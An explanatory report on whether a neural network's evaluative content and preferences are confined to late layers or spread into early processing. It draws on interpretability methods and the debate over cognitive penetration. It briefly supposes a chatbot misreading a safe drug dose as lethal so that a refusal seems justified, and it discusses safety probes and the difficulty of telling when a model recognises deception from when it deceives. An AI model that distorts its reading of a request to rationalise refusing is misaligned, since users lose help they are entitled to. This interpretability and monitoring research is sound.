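# Are a neural network's values confined to late decision stages or spread through its perception?

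## What are a network's values, and where could they sit?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a reply or a label, by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer performs a fairly simple mathematical operation on long lists of numbers, called activations. Training, rather than an engineer, adjusts these operations until the outputs are right, so researchers have to work out afterward what the activations represent, which is called interpretability. A network that refuses a harmful request or rates a scene as unpleasant must carry information about good and bad somewhere between input and output. Interpretability researchers ask whether that information arises only near the end, where the response forms, or already in the layers that first process the words or picture. Philosophers and psychologists have a similar, older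 debate about whether beliefs and desires directly change what people see, which they call cognitive penetration.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they feel great, that they have just taken 8000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol and their pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, on this message and on a version in which the dose is 1000 mg. Only one digit differs, but the smaller dose is safe and the larger one can kill, so the appropriate response changes from reassurance to concern. If the model answers the 8000 mg message with concern, its activations must have come to carry something that amounts to "this is bad" somewhere between that digit and the first word of the reply. Where does that first happen?

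### Three things called "values"

The answer depends on what "this is bad" means, because "values" can refer to several things that are easy to confuse. Evaluative content is information in a network's activations about how good, bad, harmful, moral or pleasant something in the input is. In the example, it is the information that the user is in danger. A model's own preferences are representations that track what the model itself chooses, rather than what it reads about, and help cause those choices. The decision is the selection of the coming response, here a worried reply, and the decision stage is the set of layers and text positions where that selection happens.

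Recognizing something, knowing how others judge it, caring about it and acting on it are different things. A customs officer can reliably spot undeclared cigarettes in a suitcase, and know how seriously the law takes each kind of contraband, without caring about cigarette smuggling. She may even think the duty absurd. Whatever she thinks of it, she may let a suitcase through because the queue is long, or stop it because a supervisor is watching. Similarly, a film critic can correctly predict that audiences will love a comedy he hated watching.

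Language models are likely to acquire the officer's kind of knowledge. They are first trained to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing, and, as Sofroniew and colleagues point out, predicting what people in a text will say or do often requires some grasp of how they feel. A model will continue film reviews, quarrels and court reports better if it represents what counts as good or bad in them. We should therefore expect to find evaluative content in such a network, and finding it is not by itself evidence that the network favours or disfavours anything.

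Terms in the literature do not match this distinction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reserves "evaluative representation" for activations that register how much the model itself favours a thing in the situation at hand, which is an own preference in the sense used here. For example, a model may represent an ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive). An evaluative representation should predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, change when the model's evaluation of a given task changes, and affect the model's choices when altered. The second condition is the main one that separates preference from mere detection. Altering the officer's belief about what is in the suitcase would also alter what she does with it, but not her likes and dislikes. To find those, one has to keep the suitcase the same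 and vary what she wants.

In reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, "value" means the reward an agent can expect from its present state onwards. This report does not use the word in that sense. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) look for something similar in a language model, an internal estimate of whether its current strategy will achieve its goals. A plan can be likely to succeed and still be a terrible thing to do, so this estimate differs from any of the values described above.

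### How a network processes its input

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, or vector, for each. These starting vectors are the token embeddings. The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, often several dozen, which are the layers of the network. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the step from one layer to the next as

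hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where h₀ is the token embedding and hₗ the vector after block number l. The plus sign matters. A block adds its result to the vector that came in and does not replace it, so that something an early block wrote can remain there, more or less intact, for a much later block to use. This running vector is the residual stream, and each token position has its own. The Bau Lab, a university interpretability group, credits Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) with introducing the idea.

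Each block performs two kinds of operation, attention and a feed-forward step. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant the other tokens are and adds a mixture of their information, weighted by relevance, to that token's stream. In models that write text from left to right, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward step then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last block, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token based on these scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Because the stream has the same width throughout, researchers can also apply the final matrix to the vector at an intermediate layer to see which tokens already score highest there, a technique called the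 logit lens.

"Where" therefore has two coordinates in a transformer, the layer and the token position. No layer at the position of the digit 8 can combine the number with the drug, because the words "mg of Tylenol" come later. At the position of "Tylenol", the starting vector contains only that word, so at least one round of attention has to bring in the number. No embedding in the message contains the danger of this dose, so the network has to compute it. The open question is how soon after "Tylenol", and at which layer, it does so.

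In this report, the early, middle and late layers are roughly the first, second and last thirds of a network's depth. The decision stage need not be in the late layers. For example, at the last token before a model's reply, the middle layers could determine that it will refuse, and the remaining layers could determine the wording.

Convolutional networks, for years the standard design for images, work differently. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each a grid of weights, across the picture and computes a weighted sum at every position. The results for one filter form a new grid, its feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter, for instance at vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps. The network also shrinks the maps along the way, so a unit in a higher layer covers a larger part of the picture, and the last layers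 combine information from the entire image into a score for each label. An early unit covers only a few pixels, too few to contain a snake or a wound, so any evaluative features in the first layers would have to depend on colours, textures and contours that tend to go with pleasant or unpleasant things.

A vision–language model joins an image network, called the vision encoder, to a language model. The encoder, which is now usually a transformer too, cuts the picture into square patches, treats them much like tokens and produces a vector for each. A small connecting network translates these vectors into the format of word embeddings, and the language model processes them alongside the words of the prompt. "Early" is ambiguous in such a system. The first block of the language model receives a picture that has already been through the whole encoder, so evidence of unpleasantness in that block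 does not show whether there was any in the encoder's first layers.

### The confined view and the distributed view

On the confined view, a network's early layers describe the input neutrally, representing the words, how they fit together, and who did what to whom. The network marks the result as good or bad only near the decision stage. If this is right, early layers should contain no evaluative information beyond what the description itself carries. Two inputs that match in their descriptive features but differ in how good or bad they are should have similar representations until the late layers. Changing an evaluative feature in the first third of the network should have little effect, unless it also garbles the description.

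On the distributed view, a network has and uses evaluative features from early processing onward. If so, early layers should separate good from bad even among inputs that are otherwise alike, and interfering with this separation should change what later layers compute, possibly including their description of the scene.

The word "used" is important here. Ordinary language combines description with evaluation, so the vectors for "corpse" and "bouquet" will differ in valence, meaning how positive or negative something is, as well as in many other respects. A defender of the confined view can accept that valence can be read off a word embedding, just as it can be read off a dictionary entry, but deny that the network uses it at that depth.

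There are several positions in between. Early layers might represent the valence of single words, while the valence of the whole situation, such as a cheerful message about a fatal dose, emerges only in the middle layers. Evaluative content might also arise early but go unused until much later. The architecture allows this because blocks communicate through the stream. *Talking Heads*, a paper on how layers in language models exchange information, describes models writing features into small subspaces of the stream, which later layers read. The answer could also depend on the kind of "value". Evaluative content might be spread through the network, as the distributed view holds, while the network's own preferences occupy a narrower band of layers, as in the confined view.

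### Instruments for looking inside

Researchers have four main ways of testing such claims. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from activations. To probe for danger at layer 10, one would collect the layer-10 vector h for each of a thousand messages labelled "dangerous" or "harmless", fit weights w and a constant b so that the score w·h + b separates the two groups, and then test the probe on new messages. Success shows that the information is available at that layer in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they recommend probes only as a source of hypotheses. This seriously limits their use for the present question, because a probe that finds valence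 in an early layer is compatible with both views.

Activation patching is an intervention, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) describe in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* An experimenter runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt, and records how the response changes, often as a difference between two logits. With the Tylenol messages, one could copy activations from the 8000 mg run into the 1000 mg run, one layer and position at a time, and note where the copy turns the reply from reassuring to worried. This locates activations that affect the output, but it does not show what they represent. Copying the starting vector at the digit's position will change the reply whichever theory is correct, because it amounts to retyping the dose. The copied vector encodes a number, with no evaluation in it. Kadu and colleagues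 add that patching one site at a time can miss interactions, so an effect measured for one component may not hold when another also changes.

In ablation, the researcher removes something instead of swapping it. They set a component's output to zero or to its average, or subtract the part of the vector that lies along a chosen direction. If the worried reply disappears and other abilities survive, the model needed what was removed to produce that reply. If the reply survives, that is weaker evidence that the model didn't use what was removed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, notes that redundant pathways can make a feature dispensable even though the model uses it.

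A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. A common method takes the average activation over examples of one kind, subtracts the average over examples of the opposite kind, and adds a multiple of the difference to the residual stream at a chosen layer. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, a study of a vision–language model, Zhou (2026) writes that ablation tests whether a representation is necessary for a behaviour, and steering tests whether it is sufficient. Steering tests sufficiency only under intervention, however. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the effects depend heavily on layer, strength and choice of prompts, and steering may suppress a visible symptom while the underlying computation continues unchanged. An edit can even succeed through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary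 runs, in which case it reveals something about what the model can do under intervention but little about how it normally arrives at its answer.

All four methods require a candidate to test, and sparse autoencoders can supply many. They are based on the idea that a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and having only a few of them active at once. A sparse autoencoder is a small two-layer network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to reconstruct the original from that list. Each entry, or feature, corresponds to a direction, and researchers name it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Because nobody has to supply labels beforehand, the method can find features that nobody thought to look for. It can also miss a feature a researcher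 needs, since, as Sharkey and colleagues observe, the features depend on the training data. Labelling a feature "danger" is still a hypothesis until patching, ablation or steering supports it. When such tests trace how several components feed into one another to produce a behaviour, researchers call the result a circuit.

### Why the choice of layer matters

Companies that monitor their models with probes already have to choose which layer to probe. Google DeepMind uses probes to catch users who seek help with cyberattacks from its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up in which the probe takes its input from one fixed layer in the middle of the model. The paper stresses that harmful requests in this field closely resemble legitimate ones from people who defend computer systems. A probe in the middle of the network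 can pick up the difference between attack and defence if it is present there in usable form. If the network draws that distinction only when it settles on a response, the probe can use only the topic and vocabulary that attackers and defenders share, and will raise false alarms.

A monitor also has to target the right kind of "value". Sharkey and colleagues expect that it may be hard to tell features that only recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it. They still see a use for a monitor that flags both, since it would catch the cases where the network itself is deceptive. Its operators would need to know, though, that an alarm may mean only that the network has recognised deception in its input, such as a chapter of a crime novel that the user pasted in.

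The two views imply different places to edit a model's values. If evaluation is confined, a developer can intervene near the decision stage and change what the model does with a request without changing how it interprets the request. If evaluation is distributed, a late edit leaves the earlier evaluative features in place, where they may still affect the output by another route, and an early edit may change what the model takes the input to be. In current practice, developers mostly choose layers by results. Billa reports that practitioners find steering layers by trial and error and tend to start from the middle, and *Where to Steer* (2026) describes the more systematic procedure of trying every layer and keeping the one with the largest average effect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, choose the layers for detection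 and steering separately, and distinguish a vector's effect on the model's perception of a text from its power to elicit a behaviour. A plain sweep over layers cannot make that last distinction, because it favours any layer where steering changes the reply, whether the model now mistakes a safe dose of Tylenol for a dangerous one or has only become more cautious in its answers.

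## What would count as values shaping perception?

Psychologists had to separate changes in perception from changes in response long before researchers began steering language models. In 1947 Jerome Bruner published "Value and need as organizing factors in perception", which argued that values and needs determine how people perceive the world, down to the lowest levels of the visual system. About 300 experiments followed in the next decade. Hungry people were more likely to see food, poor children overestimated the size of coins more than richer children did, and people found taboo words harder to recognise. Pylyshyn's *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition* (1999) recounts this history and disputes the conclusion that many psychologists drew from it, that perception is continuous with thought. A child who overestimates the size of a coin may see it as larger than it is, or she may see it accurately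 and overestimate only when she reports its size.

Interest in the idea has revived. In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl count more than 175 papers since 1995 that report direct effects of mental states on what people see. These papers report, for example, that desired objects look closer, that the world looks darker to people who have been thinking about unethical actions, and that words related to morality are easier to see. Firestone and Scholl find no compelling evidence in any of them and blame a handful of recurring errors of method. But much of the disagreement is about definitions. Two researchers can accept the same result and still disagree about whether it shows cognition penetrating perception.

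### Sealed modules and early vision

The philosopher Jerry Fodor set the terms of the modern debate in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which proposed that specialised systems called modules handle perception and language processing. Each module runs quickly and automatically on one kind of input. Jenkin and Siegel list Fodor's nine marks of a module in *Cognitive Penetrability* (2015). The mark that matters most here is informational encapsulation, which means that a module can use its input and its own store of information, but not what the rest of the mind knows or wants. Fodor compared such a system to "a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database", as quoted by Quilty-Dunn in *Attention and Encapsulation*.

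Visual illusions are the best-known evidence that the visual system cannot use some of what a person knows, even when that knowledge is about what she is looking at. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Someone who has just measured the lines still sees one as longer.

An encapsulated system can still use stored information, however. Quilty-Dunn's example is how people see an object's shape from its shading. The visual system works as if light came from above and slightly to the left. This assumption is stored within the visual system rather than supplied by the picture, so using it is compatible with encapsulation.

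Fodor also argued that encapsulation would be useful. A system that uses only a small store of information is fast, which matters when a predator is near, and perception can correct false beliefs and wishful thinking only if it does not depend on them. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2015) reply in *Opening Up Vision* that speed does not require encapsulation, because people recognise objects almost as fast as they detect them, and even Pylyshyn accepts that general knowledge can affect recognition. Beliefs would make perception badly unreliable only if they could override the input, and nobody claims that they usually do. The illusions show that knowledge fails to correct what we see in those cases, but it might still contribute in others, such as when the picture is blurred or ambiguous. This last reply seems right, so the question has to be settled by experiments.

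Pylyshyn defends encapsulation for only one part of vision, which he calls early vision. He defines it by function, as the system that works out the three-dimensional surfaces of visible objects in enough detail to look the objects up in memory. He argues that this system has no access to expectations, knowledge or utilities, meaning what is important to the perceiver at the moment, so his claim covers values as well as beliefs. On his account, cognition can affect seeing only before early vision starts, by directing attention to a place or a property, and after it has finished, by helping to decide what the object is. Recognising a woman as Ms Jones, for example, requires a visual description of her and a judgement that may depend on anything one knows about her, including her habits and whereabouts. The view that a neural network's values are confined to late decision stages divides processing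 in much the same way.

### Definitions of penetration

For Pylyshyn, a system is cognitively penetrable if what the organism wants or believes can change what the system computes "in a semantically coherent way". This means the effect has to make sense given what the goal or belief is about. A fear of snakes would penetrate vision if it made a coiled rope look like a snake, but not if it only sharpened every edge in view.

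An experience can also match a belief by accident. Macpherson (2015), in *Cognitive Penetration and Nonconceptual Content*, imagines Murdo, who believes that aliens are attacking Earth. The belief causes stress, which causes a migraine, and Murdo's migraines always produce flashing lights in the upper half of his visual field. He now sees lights in the sky, which fit his belief only by luck. A requirement that the experience have its content because of the belief's content could rule this case out, but Macpherson leaves that choice to the reader. Newen and Vetter (2016), in *Why cognitive penetration of our perceptual experience is still the most plausible account*, consider a semantic relation too strong a requirement. They require only a systematic causal link from the content of the thought to the percept, which also excludes Murdo's lights.

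Macpherson distinguishes two claims about cognitive penetration that are often conflated, one about early visual processing and one about conscious experience. On her own definition, which concerns experience, cognition penetrates experience if two people could have experiences with different contents because the contents of their cognitive states differ, even though the object, the viewing conditions, the state of the sense organ and perhaps the focus of attention are the same. Philosopher Susanna Siegel's definition is similar, but it requires that both people attend to the same things and expressly includes affective states, such as emotions, among the possible causes. Raftopoulos (2017), in *Pre-cueing, the Epistemic Role of Early Vision, and the Cognitive Impenetrability*, quotes Siegel's definition with approval, apart from its treatment of attention. For networks, the claim about processing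 is more useful because researchers can test it without deciding whether a network has experiences.

Dustin Stokes, another philosopher, defines penetration by its consequences. As Raftopoulos reports his view, an effect of cognition on perception counts if it matters for such things as whether perception can justify beliefs. In a case Quilty-Dunn describes, a frightened person's visual system boosts whatever looks snake-like in an ambiguous shape, she sees a snake, and the sight then seems to justify the fear that helped produce it. A chatbot's reasoning could be circular in the same way. If a reluctance to answer led it to represent a harmless dose of a drug as lethal, its reading of the message would no longer be an independent reason for refusing.

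### Effects that do not count

Firestone and Scholl set aside five kinds of effect that researchers also call "top-down", because each could occur even if thought had no access to visual processing.

A desire can change what a person sees by changing the input to her visual system without changing how that system works. For example, a person who wants to see darkness can close her eyes. Other cases are harder to spot. People widen their eyes in fear and narrow them in disgust, which changes how much light enters and therefore how sharply and sensitively they see. If an experiment found that fear improves the detection of faint objects, the cause might therefore be wider eyes rather than a change in visual processing.

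Context effects do not count either. A grey patch can look lighter or darker depending on what surrounds it. Psychologists sometimes describe this as an unconscious inference about the lighting, but the visual system draws it from the picture alone, in the same way every time, whatever the viewer knows about the patch. Much the same applies to effects of one sense on another. A single flash seems to flicker if several beeps accompany it. This happens in under a tenth of a second, whether or not the viewer wants it to, so the whole process could lie within perception.

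Past input can also make the visual system more sensitive to particular features. When a picture can be divided into figure and background in two ways, people tend to see the familiar shape, such as the profile of a woman in a skirt, as the figure. This preference disappears when the picture is upside down, even if viewers know what the inverted shape is. If it came from knowing what women look like, it should appear in both orientations, so Firestone and Scholl attribute it to a heightened sensitivity to certain contours.

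Their remaining exclusion, the nerve pathways that descend from higher brain areas to lower ones, is the most controversial. They accept that these pathways exist, but point out that nearly every brain region has several functions. Visual cortex also takes part in imagery, recall and reward processing, so a signal that arrives there from above need not affect seeing. Newen and Vetter reply that there are too many of these connections for a sealed visual module to be plausible, citing findings that each area of the cortex connects to about 66% of the others. They concede that researchers know little about what information the descending connections carry. Recordings of what changes in early vision would be needed to show that cognition reaches it, since the number of connections shows only that it could.

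### Pleasantness and emotion

Most of this debate concerns sight. Vetter, Badde and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating cognitive penetrability of perception across the senses*, extend it to hearing, touch, pain, balance, taste and smell. They distinguish three views of how perception relates to cognition. In the first, perception is a sealed module that contains everything from simple features to whole objects, and beliefs, intentions and memories lie outside it. In the second, the lowest processes are clearly perceptual and the highest clearly cognitive, but many intermediate stages mix the two and constantly exchange information. In the third, perception and cognition have no clear boundary, and each influences the other.

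Vetter and colleagues conclude that many, but not all, of the senses are penetrable. Penetrability seems to vary with how much a sense inherently combines information from other senses, how much indirect influence it receives from cognition, and whether pleasantness is an integral part of the percept. Pleasantness is hard to separate from the feel of a caress or the taste of spicy food, whereas one can see a line as long without finding it pleasant or unpleasant. In one experiment, participants sniffed an odour labelled "parmesan cheese" or "vomit". When the label changed, they did not recognise the odour as the one they had smelled before. A sceptic could still attribute that failure to memory or judgement.

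Bruner's coins, as he interpreted them, would be an example of values shaping perception, because an evaluation alters the perception of something else, the coins' size. The cheese experiment would not be, even if the smell itself changes, because it is a belief about what something is that alters a percept that includes an evaluation.

Emotion is hard to classify as either cognition or perception. It is closely bound up with cognition but partly uses separate brain pathways, and some theorists regard emotions as perceptions. The classification can decide whether an effect counts as cognitive penetration. If fear is a cognitive state, a rope that looks like a snake to a frightened person is a case of penetration. If fear is a kind of perception, the effect stays within perception, as when beeps make a flash seem to flicker, and is compatible with the impenetrability thesis. Vetter and colleagues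 decline to classify emotions as clearly cognitive and leave them out of their review. Siegel's definition avoids the problem because it counts emotions as possible causes however they are classified.

### Where the border lies, and whether attention crosses it

A similar problem affects the visual system as a whole. Firestone and Scholl apply their thesis to all visual processing and to the conscious percept, whereas Pylyshyn limits his to early vision. Moore (1999), in *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception*, objects that early vision is at best one component of perception, so sealing it off would not seal off the rest. Newen and Vetter argue that a large module probably contains processes most people would call cognitive, while a small one has to shrink each time researchers with better instruments find an influence within it.

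Jenkin and Siegel note that the literature uses "early vision" to mean processing in a particular part of the brain, processing that yields basic properties such as shape and colour, or whatever part of vision is isolated from cognition. In the last sense, early vision is impenetrable by definition. To test whether it is impenetrable, researchers have to identify the early stage in some other way. Raftopoulos uses timing. Signals take about 100 milliseconds to sweep forward through the visual areas, and exchanges among those areas continue until about 120 to 150 milliseconds after the picture appears. On his reading of the evidence, attention that cognition directs while a person is looking takes effect only after that, so he counts late vision as penetrable and early vision as not.

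The hardest cases for Raftopoulos are those in which attention begins before the picture appears. Attention here means a person's selective focus on a place, feature or object, not the transformer operation of the same name. If an experimenter tells people to expect something red, the neurons that respond to red become more active in advance, and the difference remains 80 milliseconds after the picture appears, well within early vision. Raftopoulos replies that the instruction sets the starting values of the process but doesn't change its equations. Early vision still extracts information about every object in the scene, including those that nobody mentioned.

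Ogilvie and Carruthers present an experiment that fits this reply less well. Li and colleagues (2004) trained macaques on a display of five bars: one in the centre, one beyond each end of it and one on either side. In one task the monkey had to look towards the side to which the end bars were shifted, and in the other towards the side bar that was closer to the centre. Coloured bars signalled which task to do, and the researchers showed the same 25 arrangements in both. They recorded single neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. During the end-bar task, the neurons' responses changed a lot when the end bars moved and hardly at all when the side bars moved. During the side-bar task, the reverse was true. Attending to the location, by contrast, only made the responses stronger overall.

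Neurons at the bottom of the visual hierarchy thus encoded different information in response to the same picture, depending on what the monkey was trying to do. Ogilvie and Carruthers accept that one could call this attention, but its effects depend on the content of the goal, which they consider incompatible with Pylyshyn's theory. The study is good evidence that goals influence early visual areas. It doesn't show whether the monkeys saw the bars differently, and a task is not quite a value, although the monkeys presumably cared about getting it right.

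Quilty-Dunn thinks that no effect of attention, however early, violates encapsulation. Encapsulation concerns which stored representations a process can compute with, while perception is penetrated if the content of a thought affects the content of a percept. Suppose people see desired objects as closer. If the system that estimates distance uses the desire itself to adjust its estimate, it is not encapsulated. But if the desire directs attention to the object, and attention makes it look closer by boosting its signal, the system uses only the stronger signal and remains encapsulated. By this reasoning, the visual system of Li's monkeys could be both penetrated and encapsulated, which would make both camps partly right.

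Some philosophers would still distinguish perception from cognition even if encapsulation failed. Ogilvie and Carruthers define the visual system as the brain mechanisms that specialise in analysing signals from the retina, even if those mechanisms also get information from elsewhere. According to Quilty-Dunn, Ned Block accepts that penetration is widespread and distinguishes perception by the format of its representations. In one version, perceptual representations resemble pictures and cognitive ones resemble sentences. Format does little to separate perception from cognition in a transformer, because every layer reads and writes vectors of the same kind.

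### Influence now and influence through learning

Quilty-Dunn understands encapsulation as a restriction on what information a system can use at a given moment, which allows the system's stored information to change over time, even under the influence of concepts and goals. Vetter and colleagues give the example of a bird watcher who at first identifies a species by deliberately checking its features, and after long practice sees which species it is without checking. Cognition has certainly influenced what she perceives, but once the skill is automatic, she may no longer need to consult her knowledge of birds. Theorists disagree about whether this history makes her perception cognitively penetrated.

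Some theorists trace the Müller-Lyer illusion to growing up among rectangular buildings, where people learn what the corners of rooms imply about length. The illusion's arrowheads resemble those corners. Ogilvie and Carruthers mention evidence against this explanation. Children who had been functionally blind from birth were susceptible to the illusion as soon as cataract surgery allowed them to see, before they could have learned it from looking at rooms.

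Learned influence reaches every layer of a neural network, because training compares the output with a target and uses the error to adjust the weights throughout. If training rewards polite refusals, that preference can affect how even the earliest layers process words. In ordinary use the weights are fixed, so the question is whether an evaluative state active during a run changes early processing in that same run. If a probe finds more valence in an early layer after safety training, it has detected learned influence, but the layer may still compute its result from the input alone.

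### Criteria for a network

An experiment would have to meet four conditions to show that a network's values shape its perception. First, the influence must come from an evaluative state, such as a preference of the network's own, that the experimenter can vary while the input stays the same. Li's experiment is a good model, since the monkeys saw identical bars under different goals. It is harder to copy in a language model because an instruction such as "you hate recommending drugs" is itself part of the text. Its effect on the words after it may be only a context effect, like that of a bright border on a grey patch. A cleaner test would steer a preference that other tests have already located, or compare copies of the model that fine-tuning has given different preferences, though a difference in perception between the copies could also be learned.

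Researchers need to define the early stage without presupposing whether values shape it. They could first find the layers where basic descriptive properties become available, such as the drug and dose in a message about Tylenol or the contours in a photograph, and then test for evaluative influence. Defining the stage as the first third of the layers would be convenient, but it would not specify what those layers do. The pattern of connections is not enough to identify the stage either. *Revisiting the empirical case against perceptual modularity* (Masrour, Nirshberg and colleagues, 2015) describes encapsulation as the thesis that some component of perception receives input only from units lower in the hierarchy. In a network without feedback connections, every layer meets that condition, including the last.

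The influence also has to be direct and related to the content of the value. If a model writes "this looks dangerous" and then reads its own sentence, the influence is indirect because the model has changed its input, much as a person does by moving her eyes. A strong steering vector may also alter early processing simply by damaging it. If a vector for aversion to drug overdoses makes the model represent doses as larger, the effect fits the content of the aversion. But if a random vector of the same length has the same effect, or if the model's representations of city names change just as much, the change is more like general damage than an effect of the aversion.

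Finally, the representation of the input has to change, not just the response. Jenkin and Siegel give the example of someone picking blueberries who wants them to be ripe. She might see small green berries as fat and blue, or she might see them correctly and conclude that they are good enough for a pie. To tell these apart in a network, researchers need to measure its representation of the input separately from its response. In the Tylenol case, they could check whether activations at the early stage still encode 1000 mg after the intervention. If they do, but the reply has turned from reassurance to alarm, the intervention probably changed the evaluation or the decision.

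Finding evaluative content in an early layer does not by itself meet any of these conditions. A smoke detector classifies the air in a hotel room as dangerous using a threshold its manufacturer set, with no access to what the manager or the guests want. An early layer could likewise give "corpse" a negative valence and "bouquet" a positive one from associations stored in its weights, just as the human visual system uses its stored assumption about light. Such a layer would be both evaluative and encapsulated. It would still count against the confined view if later layers used the valence. Penetration is the further claim that what the network itself favours changes how it represents its input.

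## Which errors have misled studies of human perception, and can they recur in networks?

When a mood or a desire changes what people report about a picture, it may have changed how they see the picture or only what they say about it. Firestone and Scholl describe six errors, or pitfalls, that lead researchers to assume a change in seeing. They illustrate each pitfall with published effects that follow-up studies traced to it. The same errors can recur in research on neural networks. When steering or retraining changes a model's answers, researchers may assume that it also changed how the model perceives its input.

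### Effects that persist where they should cancel

The El Greco fallacy is named after a mistaken explanation of why El Greco painted elongated figures. People once supposed that he had a severe astigmatism that stretched everything he saw. But it would have stretched his view of the canvas equally, so the two distortions would have cancelled out and his figures would have had normal proportions.

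Firestone and Scholl turned the fallacy into a test. Banerjee and colleagues (2012) had found that people who reflected on unethical actions rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated the study but replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If unethical thoughts made the world look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should disappear. Participants who had reflected on unethical actions still picked a darker patch, so a change in perception cannot explain the effect. According to Firestone and Scholl, nearly all studies in the field look for an effect only where the theory predicts one.

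The test works only if the distortion affects the scale as much as the thing it measures. In another experiment, people matched one doorway-like gap to another while holding a wide rod across their bodies, which supposedly makes such gaps look narrower. Hackel and colleagues objected that people would see only the first gap as something to walk through. Firestone and Scholl replied that they had asked participants to imagine walking through both.

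In a network, an intervention can shift the instrument that measures its effect. Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector v, with strength α, to the residual stream at some layer, and a danger probe with weights w reads the same layer. The probe's score becomes

w·(h + αv) + b = (w·h + b) + α(w·v)

If v and w came from the same examples, w·v will usually be large, and steering will raise the score whatever the network does with the message. Moving the probe to a later layer doesn't fully solve this, because each block adds to the stream and much of αv may remain. Researchers can subtract this direct contribution or measure something the vector doesn't contain, such as the dose the model represents. They can also use reference messages in the role of the grey patches, asking the model which one is as dangerous as the message about Tylenol. If steering makes every message seem more dangerous,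 the references are affected too and the model should choose the same one as before, so a changed choice would need another explanation.

Automatic scoring can fail in a similar way. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steers models towards obeying a system instruction that conflicts with the user's. When the instruction concerned verb tense, very strong steering produced an artifact in the automatic check, while the text became distorted and stopped answering the question. The researchers then used a stricter measure of compliance and read the high-scoring outputs themselves.

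### Judgements mistaken for perceptions

Witt and colleagues (2004) found that people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged it to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one did. They took this to mean that effort makes things look farther away. But someone who has struggled to reach a target may conclude that it is farther than it looks. Woods and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment, but asked some participants how far away the target visually appeared and others how far away they felt it was, taking nonvisual factors into account. Only the second group showed the effect.

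Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, put a similar pair of questions to two Claude models, using 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Asked which line is actually longer, the models gave the illusory answer in at most 13% of cases, and the larger model did so in under 1%. They gave it much more often when asked which line looks longer, and still did so in 71 to 89% of cases after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal. People respond in much the same way, but Watanabe cautions that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. Asking how things look tells us less about a network than about a person, because a model can answer from text alone.

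With a network, researchers can measure the representation separately. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether a human or an AI had written various German texts. Probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made the answers worse on average. To locate this change, Laubrock copied internal states between versions of a model from before and after a stage of post-training. In both models tested, from the middle of the network onwards, copying the states at the question that followed the text transferred the change, but copying the states at the text itself did not. Post-training had mainly changed how the models used their representations of the text, although in one of the two the text states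 in the lower layers also contributed.

*Commit2Drive* (2026), a paper on driving models, tests a system called ORION, which has one set of outputs that report what it perceives and another that answers questions in words. The paper reports that ORION's verbal answers about hazards contradicted its perception on 12.9% of the video frames scored, and that the verbal answer was wrong in 84% of the scored disagreements. Anyone who judged ORION's perception only by its verbal answers would have underestimated it.

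### Answers that the experiment invites

In a well-known experiment by Bhalla and Proffitt (1999), people given a heavy backpack to wear without explanation judged a hill to be steeper than people without one did. In a later study, more than three quarters of participants guessed that the backpack was meant to alter their estimates. When Durgin and colleagues (2009) told participants that the backpack held equipment for monitoring them during the climb, the effect disappeared. Among participants given no explanation, only those who had guessed the hypothesis showed the effect.

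Balcetis and Cole, who have reported effects of desire on perceived distance, object that a cover story creates expectations of its own. Firestone and Scholl ask what those expectations could be. Participants given the cover story made the same estimates as people without a backpack. If the objection were right, these participants would have seen a steeper hill and then, for no apparent reason, lowered their estimates by exactly enough to cancel the difference. That seems unlikely, so the cover-story result remains good evidence.

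A prompt can have this effect even on a model that doesn't want to please anyone, because the wording alone can make one answer more likely. In one condition, Watanabe told the models that one line was slightly longer than the other and then asked, "Even so, which line looks longer?" On the illusions, the line he called longer was always the one that the illusion makes look shorter, so an answer against the statement would seem to show the illusion at work. But Watanabe used the same wording on control drawings that contain no illusion. When the larger model named either line in these drawings, it chose the one he had called longer about 84% of the time. The smaller model, without extended reasoning, chose the other line 69% of the time, apparently because it took "even so" as a hint, and this tendency alone would have looked like the effect of an illusion.

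### Sensitivity and criterion

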